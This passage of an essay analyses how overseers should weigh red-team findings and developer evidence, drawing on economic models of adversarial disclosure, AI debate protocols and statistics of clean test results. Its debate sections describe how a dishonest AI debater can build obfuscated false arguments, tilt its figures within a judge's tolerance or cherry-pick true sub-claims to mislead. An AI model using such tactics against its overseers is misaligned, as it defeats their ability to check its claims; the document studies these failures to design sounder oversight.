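The result also depends on the form the bias takes. In this model, the bias is a head start, which enough evidence can overcome. Botelho describes a 2000 reply by Farmer and Pecorino in which the bias multiplies the evidence instead. Competition then fails to remove the bias and can make it worse. For example, if an overseer counts every failure twice, both sides still produce four passes per failure, and the final estimate is 33% instead of 20%. An overseer who is more impressed by a vivid failure than by a dull pass has this kind of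 bias, and hearing from the developer will not correct it.

### Why not use one neutral investigator?

In the first row of the table, the two sides together carry out about 314 runs and show the overseer 158 of them. A neutral tester who published everything would need only 158 runs to provide as many results. Still, one argument for advocates is that neutral investigators may not search hard enough.

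*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers an overseer who can't observe how hard anyone searches and can only tie rewards to the final decision. Suppose the overseer can tighten the rules on a system, loosen them or leave them alone. One search is for reasons to tighten them and another is for reasons to loosen them. Each takes one day's work and succeeds 30% of the time. If both succeed, the reasons offset each other and the overseer leaves the rules alone, as if nobody had searched.

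Paying a neutral investigator a bonus for leaving the rules alone would reward idleness, so the bonus has to be for a change. One search, which takes a day, produces a change 30% of the time, and two produce one 42% of the time. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the bonus must be at least 8.3 days' pay to make that search worth doing. The investigator then earns 3.5 days' pay on average for two days' work. If two advocates instead do one search each, and each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way, each succeeds 21% of the time. A bonus of 4.8 days' pay is enough for each, and the pair cost two days' pay on average. If each search succeeded more than half the time, adding the second would make a change less likely, so no bonus for a change would persuade a neutral investigator to do both.

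This argument is weaker for AI testing than for most investigations, because an overseer who runs the test platform can count the runs and pay for them directly, whatever the results. The argument applies better to work that nobody can measure, such as thinking up a new kind of attack.

### Equal opportunity, not equal numbers

In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the cost of finding rare evidence limits its influence. If the evidence already exists and costs nothing to show, something else has to limit its influence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows that the overseer can do this by controlling how much prominence each side's evidence could receive.

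In their example, an observation is 9 one time in five and 4 otherwise, so the true mean is 5. Suppose these are severity scores, and the red team and the developer each hold 20 nines and 80 fours. The red team wants a high average, so it shows only nines, while the developer wants a low one and shows only fours. If the overseer averages equal numbers of scores from each side, the result is 6.5 instead of 5.

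Now suppose every score has its own slot, assigned before anybody knows the results, and the slot stays empty if its owner withholds the score. The red team fills 20 slots with nines and the developer fills 80 with fours. The developer reports four times as many scores as the red team, although both had the same opportunity to report. The average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5.

The method works because deviations above and below a mean always balance. The 20 nines are each 4 above the mean and the 80 fours are each 1 below it, so the deviations on each side total 80. The same holds for any distribution, however lopsided, provided both advocates draw from it. The advocates don't need to be told the mean. A score above the current average raises it and a score below lowers it, so each advocate compares its evidence with the average they jointly produce. Cao and Sun prove that, for any finite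 set of evidence, every equilibrium leads to the same decision. With equal exposure and a lot of evidence, the decision approaches the truth.

All of this fails if an advocate can move the weight of its empty slots to its best items. The red team then puts all of its half of the exposure on nines, the developer puts all of its half on fours, and the average is 6.5 again. If only one score in 50 were a nine, the true mean would be 4.1, but the average would still be 6.5. If empty slots lapsed instead, the average would be 4.1. When weight can move freely, a single extreme item has as much influence as a hundred, so the decision no longer depends on how common such items are. Cao and Sun show that, on a scale with fixed ends, the overseer then does no better on average than if it ignored the evidence and guessed.

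If even a little of the weight can move, advocates change what they show. The red team starts to withhold scores that are only slightly above the mean, because showing them would reduce the weight on its worst ones. The overseer could correct this by adjusting the two sides' shares, but the right adjustment depends on the fraction of scores above the mean, which the overseer may not know.

Many procedures that look fair, such as giving each side ten pages, ten minutes or its ten best examples, let each side use its whole allowance on its most extreme evidence. To copy Cao and Sun's scheme, an overseer would register the test cases beforehand, divide them between the sides, forbid substitutes and give no extra prominence to the cases that remain. Selection would still make the estimate less precise. If scores are spread evenly over the scale, the estimate has 25% more variance than one based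 on all the evidence.

Equal exposure is also wrong if the two sides hold different kinds of evidence. The side whose favourable results lie further from the truth should get less than half of the exposure. This is probably the red team if it uses attacks designed to produce extreme scores, but the overseer would need to know a good deal about both sets of evidence to calculate the correct share.

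### Questioning the other side about what it left out

The developer can also respond by attacking the red team's report itself. This kind of cross-examination provides evidence about whether the red team is hiding something, but no new evidence about the system. In *Cross-Examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2021) give an example where cross-examination makes decisions much worse.

A patient suffers harm after treatment and sues. Going by the harm alone, there is a 68% chance that the care was bad. The patient may be hiding an old medical record showing a condition that explains the harm. If the record exists, the doctor's side has a 70% chance of finding it. Without cross-examination, the court gets 20.9% of such cases wrong.

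Now suppose the doctor's lawyer can question the patient. The questions always catch a patient who is hiding a record, but they also make some honest patients look evasive. The lawyer wants as many patients as possible to look evasive, but the court must still take an evasive answer seriously. The lawyer's best questions therefore leave the court exactly undecided after an evasive answer, in which case it finds for the doctor. Changing a verdict when the chances are 50-50 replaces some mistakes in the patient's favour with equally many in the doctor's favour, so the error rate stays at 20.9%.

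But the doctor's side now has no reason to look for old records, since questioning will expose any patient who is hiding one. The court realises this and trusts the patient less, because the doctor's failure to produce a record no longer suggests that none exists. The lawyer can then get away with much harsher questions, which 92% of honest patients fail. The error rate rises to 33.4%.

Fluet and Lanzi (2026) prove in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that cross-examination alone always makes decisions worse in their general model. They then add re-examination, in which the questioned party's own lawyer asks follow-up questions. The cross-examiner can no longer rely on questions whose effect a follow-up would undo, and the court ends up with the same information as if it had asked the questions itself. Their numerical example compares two sets of possible questions, one of which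 more easily makes people look as if they are hiding something.

| Procedure | Honest party fails | Concealing party fails | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Milder questions, cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Milder questions, with re-examination | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Harsher questions, cross-examination only | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Harsher questions, with re-examination | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

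Even with re-examination, questioning helps in one case and does slight harm in the other. Both sides search less than they would without questioning, because the party with the burden of proof has less chance of winning and its opponent can attack the report instead of looking for evidence. A court that saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time, and questioning closes little of the gap to that figure at best.

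An overseer that invites a developer to criticise a red team's report should therefore let the red team answer, or ask the questions itself. It should ask the developer for test results as well as criticisms. Fluet and Lanzi assume that questioning can't detect concealment perfectly, and note that nobody would conceal evidence if it could. A complete automatic log of the red team's attempts would make detection nearly perfect, and the overseer would learn more from it than from any amount of questioning.

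### When the sides are unequal

A developer can usually run its own model more cheaply than an outside red team can, and it has more money at stake. In the last row of the first table, a tenfold cost advantage for the developer reduces the estimated failure rate to 2% when the true rate is 20%. Having ten times as much at stake would have the same effect.

Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, found a similar bias when each side searches for evidence and shows the court only its best find. Their court treats the two submissions even-handedly, but the outcome still favours the side with cheaper searches. Suppose severity estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the critic shows the highest of four while the developer shows the lowest of four. These average 8 and 2, so the midpoint averages 5, which is correct. If the developer can afford 19 estimates, its lowest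 averages 0.5 and the midpoint falls to 4.25. Equal effort doesn't guarantee a fair result either. If the estimates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and each side picks from ten, the midpoint averages about 1.5, because the long upper tail lets the critic find estimates much further from the mean than the developer can.

Daughety and Reinganum doubt that a court could undo this bias, because the court doesn't see the withheld evidence, how long each side searched or what distribution the evidence came from. An overseer of AI tests is in a better position, since it can give both sides the same number of test runs and log how they use them.

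Even a weak opponent is much better than none. In Cao and Sun's model, with severity scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a true mean of 5, a red team with all the exposure pushes the decision to 10. Giving the developer 1% of the exposure lowers it to 9.1, and giving it 10% lowers it to 7.5. The same numbers apply in reverse when a small red team faces a developer that dominates the discussion.

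With unequal access, by contrast, competition between the red team and the developer corrects overstated faults better than it uncovers missed ones. Milgrom and Roberts's argument holds only if somebody both wants to reveal the truth and can prove it. If a red team exaggerates, the developer has the test logs and usage data to show it. If the system is worse than the red team realises, the evidence may be on the developer's servers, where the only people who want it known can't get it. Unequal access also gives the overseer a reason to notice when a developer fails to rebut a claim that its own data could easily settle.

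Some findings have no opponent. A company's internal red team may report to managers who all want to launch, and nobody may feel responsible for defending an abandoned open-weight model. The overseer can then appoint someone to argue the other side, but recruiting more fault-finders is not a substitute. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, each party may reveal less because others might reveal something, and adding a party can leave the overseer worse off. Publishing a working attack can be a costly disclosure.

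Two sides with equal resources and the same evidence can still mislead an overseer who is poor at judging what the evidence means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that hears an interpretation from each side and picks the one that seems more likely. If the court never misjudged which was more likely, both sides would have to offer the most likely interpretation, because an opponent could beat any other. When the court makes mistakes, both sides are tempted to exaggerate, and its decisions favour the side with the less likely and more extreme story. The bias disappears as the evidence accumulates or the court's judgement improves.

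Most of these models concern a quantity, such as a failure rate or an average severity, for which favorable evidence can offset unfavorable evidence. When the question is instead whether a system can produce a working plan to attack the power grid, a thousand harmless replies don't rebut a report that it did. The developer has to show that the plan wouldn't work or that the system didn't produce it.

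## Theory: debate protocols in which one flaw can decide

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose output is too long or difficult for a person to review. One model, usually called Alice, defends a claim. Another, Bob, attacks part of it, Alice defends that part in more detail, Bob attacks part of that defence, and so on. The overseer, here called the judge, checks only the last part in dispute, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate. This is meant to spare the judge most of the work of weighing everything the two sides show, which an overseer has to do when they disagree about an average.

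*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with the task of counting the primes below some very large number. Alice states a total and a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, so Bob disputes one half. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left. The judge confirms that Alice's counts added up at each stage and checks whether that number is prime. Even for a range of a billion numbers, this takes only about 30 rounds.

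The method depends on the assumption that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They show that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can reach the right answer to a very large class of problems, including some that would take an astronomical number of steps to solve directly. But perfect play may need unlimited computing power. In the example of counting primes, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, so he must be able to count the primes himself.

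Irving and colleagues also want a debater to win by refuting one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent made. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for any point they leave unanswered. The one-flaw rule keeps debates short because the judge doesn't have to review every point.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show how little the judge has to read to decide a debate. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Alice loses the debate, even if every other step is correct. For a calculation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it.

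Bob, the fault-finder, reports one flaw in a calculation of perhaps a million steps, but the judge doesn't need to discount it for how hard he searched, because a correct calculation has no wrong steps to find. That holds only if an honest Alice never makes a mistake. For Bob's silence to count in Alice's favour, he must also be able to find any mistake she makes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues meet both conditions by assuming all-powerful debaters.

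### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people debating physics problems could often build a dishonest argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong without either knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose Alice wants to persuade the judge that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. A quick test shows Bob that RSA-2048 is not prime, so he knows Alice is wrong somewhere. To say where, he would have to know roughly where the factors are, and finding that out is the hard problem that much of cryptography relies on. Barnes and Christiano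 doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest proof, but they think the tricks in the physics debates were much harder to recognise.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks another claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice can then defend each assertion in the same way, with a new claim each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

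Suppose the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 at random and finds nothing wrong. This would happen 98% of the time with Alice's false argument and every time with a flawless one, so the clean result multiplies the odds in her favour by only 1.02. Bob's failure to name a flaw is equally uninformative if he would have failed whether or not there was one. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument.

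A failed search is good evidence only if the judge has reason to think it would have found a flaw if there were one. Bob may know that he would have found one but be unable to prove it, for example because his confidence comes from having seen many similar problems. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such arguments are either short or so robust that they fail only if many steps are wrong.

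Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, took the first option. Alice has to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power, but debate is limited to arguments short enough to write out in full.

### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues took the second option in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of saying which is false. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with that sub-claim as the new topic, and the judge rules on the last one. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error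 and loses points if she is wrong.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's 100 sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob can say that the main claim fails because one of them is false, while giving each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is very probably true, in which case Bob's figure for it is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Bob can therefore dispute her argument without locating its flaw, and Alice has to find a flaw in his probabilities.

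A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If Alice has 100 true sub-claims and needs all of them, Bob can again say that one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He is wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims has a ρ of 100, while one that rests on many independent pieces of evidence can have a ρ of 4 or less.

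If Alice can offer only an unstable argument, she loses whether or not her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions. The first version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and fixed in a July 2026 revision.

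Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the original version, Barnes pointed out that the result excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, and said that it does not solve the examples from 2020. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments. They show that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument, but a judge may struggle to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

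### Sampling sub-claims at random

Four of the same researchers went on to publish a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their example, the judge would accept a claim if most of the published papers on a topic were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so 50 are enough, and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be false. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding a false one.

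If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false one would overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of computation that is equivalent to stability. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, making the total as small as possible while the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. That total is the fractional block sensitivity. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a critical set, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

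Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical set, since correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1. If the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

| Alice's argument | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of hitting one |
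|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A proof that needs all of its 66 steps | 1 | 66 | 1.5% |

Bob can also use the weights to decide where to look when some sub-claims matter more than others. If the claim needed both a majority of the papers and one particular dataset to be genuine, the dataset would get a weight of 1 and the total weight would rise to 4.9. Bob would then check the dataset about 20% of the time and each paper 1.2% of the time.

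If a sub-claim is too hard to judge directly, Alice splits it up and Bob samples again. After d rounds, Bob has caught a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d debates to catch one reliably. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the final level has 970,299 sub-claims to check. With a ρ of 4, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates catch it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for judgements. If every step had a sensitivity of 4, any such method that was right 95% of the time would need at least 58 judgements.

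Bob does little here beyond arithmetic and a random choice, so it is unclear why the judge needs him. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They show that a single untrusted model can prove its result to a judge who makes a few spot checks, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong. But their method requires specifying the whole calculation in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split up her claim as the debate proceeds.

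### An honest debater who makes mistakes

Li and colleagues guarantee that an honest Alice wins, but only if she can answer every sub-claim correctly. Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar assumption. A real model that has assessed 99 papers will probably have misjudged a few. The calculations below use the example from Li and colleagues' paper but do not appear in it.

Suppose the main claim is true, and Alice has a 2% chance of being wrong about each of her 66 supporting papers, independently of the others. She makes 1.3 mistakes on average, and her chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.98^66, or about 74%. If Bob can search all 66 papers and choose which one to dispute, he will beat her about three times in four. Yet the claim would still hold with 16 mistakes, and the chance that she makes 17 or more is less than one in a trillion. If Bob has to dispute a paper picked at random,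 he beats her only 2% of the time.

| How Bob came by the false paper | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He checked one paper at random | 2% | at least 26% | at least 13 |
| He searched all 66 and reported one | 74% | 100% | 1.4 |

The judge sees the same false paper in both cases, but it is strong evidence against the claim in the first and very weak evidence in the second. Checking the paper again wouldn't help the judge work out which case applies. Bob's search does no harm if he reports every result, because the judge can then count the false papers among all 66. If Alice is right about the other 33, the claim holds with up to 16 false papers and fails with 17.

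This matters for the protocol because Bob makes the random choice himself. He gains nothing by cheating if Alice is faultless, but if she can make mistakes, a Bob trained to win would learn to dispute the papers he knows to be false. The judge or a trusted program would therefore have to make the choice.

Even if the judge draws papers fairly, drawing repeatedly and letting one false paper decide can make an honest Alice lose. Checking ten different papers at random catches a false claim at least 96% of the time, but also catches an honest Alice in a mistake 18% of the time. It would be better to check 30 papers and reject the claim only if three or more are false. An honest Alice then loses about 2% of the time, and a false claim gets through less than 1% of the time.

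Honest mistakes are a bigger problem in longer debates. Suppose a debate has three levels and a ρ of 4, and Alice errs only at the lowest level, on 2% of sub-claims. When her main claim is true, she loses 2% of debates. When it is false, she may lose as few as 3.5%, because the lie is only certain to add about 1.6 percentage points. Telling the two cases apart with 95% reliability would take over a thousand debates, compared with about 190 if Alice made no honest mistakes.

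A developer's claims about its model also differ in how many failures they allow. If the developer claims that the model never gives out a working attack plan, one confirmed plan refutes the claim, just as one wrong step breaks a proof that needs every step. A claim that fewer than 5% of harmful requests succeed is more like the claim about the 66 papers, because it can be true even if some requests succeed.

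### Allowing for small errors

One way to protect an honest debater is to let the judge decide how much a mistake matters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did this in their experiments for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They dropped the 2018 rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. The judge then has to work out whether the error affects the conclusion, which the one-flaw rule was meant to avoid.

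Another approach is to have the debaters say how sure they are. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, so that Bob could attack a weak point only if Alice had overstated it. But the scoring has to reward accurate probabilities. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a sub-claim with a 98% chance of being true, which the honest debater rates at 98% and the dishonest one at 99.99%. If the higher figure wins whenever the sub-claim is true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore use a rule that penalises confident errors heavily. With a logarithmic penalty, the dishonest debater loses 9.2 points when the sub-claim is false, compared with 3.9 for the honest one, and loses nearly twice as much on average. Under such a rule, if Alice gave each of her 66 papers a 98% chance of being true, she would lose little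 when Bob found a false one.

Doubly-efficient debate tolerates small errors. Alice states a probability for each step, and if Bob disputes one, the judge rules against her only if her figure is off by more than a set amount. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a version in which this tolerance is at most 1/600 if errors in the steps can shift the final probability by no more than their own size. Settling one dispute would then take at least 19 million samples of the judgement in question. These numbers are chosen to make the proof work rather than for practical use, but they show that a judge who forgives small errors may need a lot of data to tell them from larger ones.

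Holland and colleagues also found that Alice can exploit the tolerance by shifting each of her figures slightly in one direction without ever losing a dispute. What these shifts reveal about some other question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. She can do something similar by choosing which true sub-claims to use. For example, while correctly arguing that a drug works, she could cite only the papers that flatter one manufacturer. The judge would reach the right verdict on the drug but would also have seen selected evidence about the manufacturer. Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by having Bob check several rounds together, so that he can catch a persistent tilt too small to dispute in any single round.

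## What one reported failure and a clean result are worth

In the debate example, a false paper was strong evidence if Bob had checked one paper at random and weak evidence if he had searched all 66. The same calculation works for a red team whose attempts are independent of each other. Let q₁ be the chance that a single attempt makes a bad system fail, and q₀ the chance that it makes an acceptable system fail. Against the bad system, N attempts all miss with probability (1 − q₁)^N. A report that the team found at least one failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of

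[1 − (1 − q₁)^N] / [1 − (1 − q₀)^N]

A clean result (a search that finds no failure) has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^N. This is below 1, so the result is evidence that the system is acceptable.

Suppose q₁ is 2% and q₀ is 0.5%. Both rates are hypothetical, and the calculations that use them here don't come from a published study.

| Attempts (N) | Chance of a finding, bad system | Chance of a finding, acceptable system | A finding favours "bad" by | A clean result favours "acceptable" by |
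|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 4.9% | 3.7 to 1 | 1.16 to 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2.2 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.09 to 1 | about 2,000 to 1 |

After a short search, a finding is worth nearly q₁/q₀, which is 4 here. As the search gets longer, a finding becomes weaker evidence and a clean result becomes stronger evidence, as in the urn example.

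If the overseer doesn't know how long the team searched, and considers 10 and 500 attempts equally likely, a finding has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. This is lower than 2.4, the average of the ratios for 10 attempts (3.7) and 500 attempts (1.09), because long searches produce most of the findings, so a reported failure makes it more likely that the team made 500 attempts.

Grading errors weaken both kinds of result. If the grader wrongly flags a harmless output on 0.5% of attempts, a reported failure from ten attempts is worth 2.3 to 1 instead of 3.7 to 1, because acceptable systems produce reported failures almost twice as often. If the grader instead misses half of all real failures, the clean result from 500 attempts is worth about 44 to 1 instead of 2,000 to 1.

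### When one failure counts in a system's favour

A team that reports only that it found something withholds most of its evidence. Over 500 attempts, the bad system in this example would fail ten times on average and the acceptable one 2.5 times. If a complete log shows exactly one failure, the odds are about 490 to 1 in favour of the acceptable system. The log would have to show at least six failures to favour the bad one.

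If the team stopped at its first failure, the overseer needs to know on which attempt it occurred. A first failure on the tenth attempt favours the bad system by 3.5 to 1, but one after the 92nd attempt favours the acceptable system. UK AISI provided this kind of information when it reported a 40-fold difference in effort between two models. The time its red-teamers needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

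Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, makes a similar comparison for a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. An acceptable system fails half as often as a bad one, and the overseer sees every result. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds, and the table converts the bits to odds.

| Failure rate, bad and acceptable | Expected failures in 520 prompts | No failures | Exactly one failure |
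|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 2.6 and 1.3 | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for bad |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.05 and 0.03 | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.9 to 1 for bad |

At the 1% rate, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence of safety, because a bad system has a 2.8% chance of failing exactly once and an acceptable one has a 19% chance. At the 0.1% rate, even a bad system would probably not fail at all, so one failure is more than we would expect from either system and is evidence against safety.

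Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the bad system's failure rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. But above about 0.27%, both results favor the acceptable system, and the clean one only favors it more strongly. A single failure also can't favor the bad system by more than 2 to 1, because Kaur defines an acceptable system as one that fails half as often. If the overseer would accept only a system that failed a hundredth as often, one failure of a very rare kind would favor the bad system by nearly 100 to 1.

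These figures don't apply to a failure that a red team picked out of an unpublished log. The same harmful output could favour either system, depending on whether the overseer knows that at least one of the 520 prompts produced a failure or that exactly one did. At the 1% rate, "at least one" favours the bad system by 1.07 to 1, while "exactly one" favours the acceptable system by 6.8 to 1.

### How much a clean result rules out

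A clean result also limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, whatever the overseer considers acceptable. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean attempts rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Zero failures in 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and zero failures on it would give a limit of one in 701.

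For rare harms, such limits are often far too high to be reassuring. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing 520 in a row. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts each kind of claim requires, again assuming that an acceptable system fails half as often as a bad one.

| Claim | Bad system fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds move towards "acceptable" by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
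| A bad system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds move by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds move by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many prompts. Kaur states this as a pair of theorems. Suppose the overseer can afford at most M independent prompts, needs the odds to move by a factor of K, and counts a system as acceptable if its failure rate is r times the bad one's. A clean result can then be enough if the bad system's failure rate is above roughly

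ln K / [M × (1 − r)]

and can't be enough if it is below that. With 100,000 prompts and r at one half, a clean result can't even double the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, and says that the mathematics is elementary. But the formula tells an overseer, before anyone pays for a test, whether a clean result could settle the question.

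Comparing two systems takes more data than certifying one. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which is more than any of the eight suites contains.

### Prompts that succeed or fail together

The formulas so far assume independent attempts. Test authors often write many variations on a few templates, and a system that resists one variation will probably resist the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test with 520 prompts then gives about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 2% instead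 of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

Correlation between prompts weakens clean results but can strengthen findings. In the example with failure rates of 2% and 0.5%, suppose the 500 prompts form 20 families of 25, and all the prompts in a family succeed or fail together. The team has then made only 20 independent attempts. A clean result favours the acceptable system by 1.4 to 1 instead of 2,000 to 1, while a finding favours the unacceptable one by 3.5 to 1 instead of 1.09 to 1. An overseer who treats all 500 prompts as independent will therefore trust clean results too much and give findings too little weight.

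The extreme case is a campaign in which each prompt builds on the last, which Kaur counts as one trial. Its prompts share one person's skills and blind spots, so if that person never thinks of the attack that would work, the hundredth prompt will fail for the same reason as the first. Kaur thinks counting each prompt separately is the most likely way for a tester to misuse the formulas to make a system look safe.

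### Measuring the search on known systems

q₁ is the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against a bad system, and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur gives two hypothetical procedures that each break 90% of bad systems. One breaks only 10% of acceptable systems, so a clean campaign is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. The other breaks 85% of acceptable systems, so a clean campaign favours the acceptable system by only 1.5 to 1, and five clean campaigns add up to 2.92 bits, or 7.6 to 1. The success rate against bad systems is therefore not enough to identify the better test.

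Improving the search can take much less work than enlarging it. If bad systems fail on a fixed set of prompts 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as one clean campaign of the better kind. Five clean campaigns of that kind would favour the acceptable system by 59,000 to 1 if they were independent, but five attackers who had learned the same techniques would probably miss the same faults.

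To estimate q₁, the overseer needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault. If nine of ten fresh campaigns find the fault, q₁ is about 90%. To estimate q₀, the overseer must run the same procedure on systems it already considers acceptable. Kaur thinks q₀ is harder to estimate and suggests using an upper limit when there is no good estimate, because overestimating q₀ makes the clean result look weaker than it is.

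A few control runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 55% to almost 100% after nine successes in ten runs, and almost 0% to about 45% after one. If the true rates are at the low end of the first range and the high end of the second, a clean campaign favours the acceptable system by 1.25 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

Some testers already run controls on part of the process. UK AISI took examples of cheating that people had identified by hand and used them to estimate how many cases a monitor missed. It therefore treats the monitor's counts as lower limits. The estimate could still be too low, since cheating that people spotted may also be easier for a monitor to spot.

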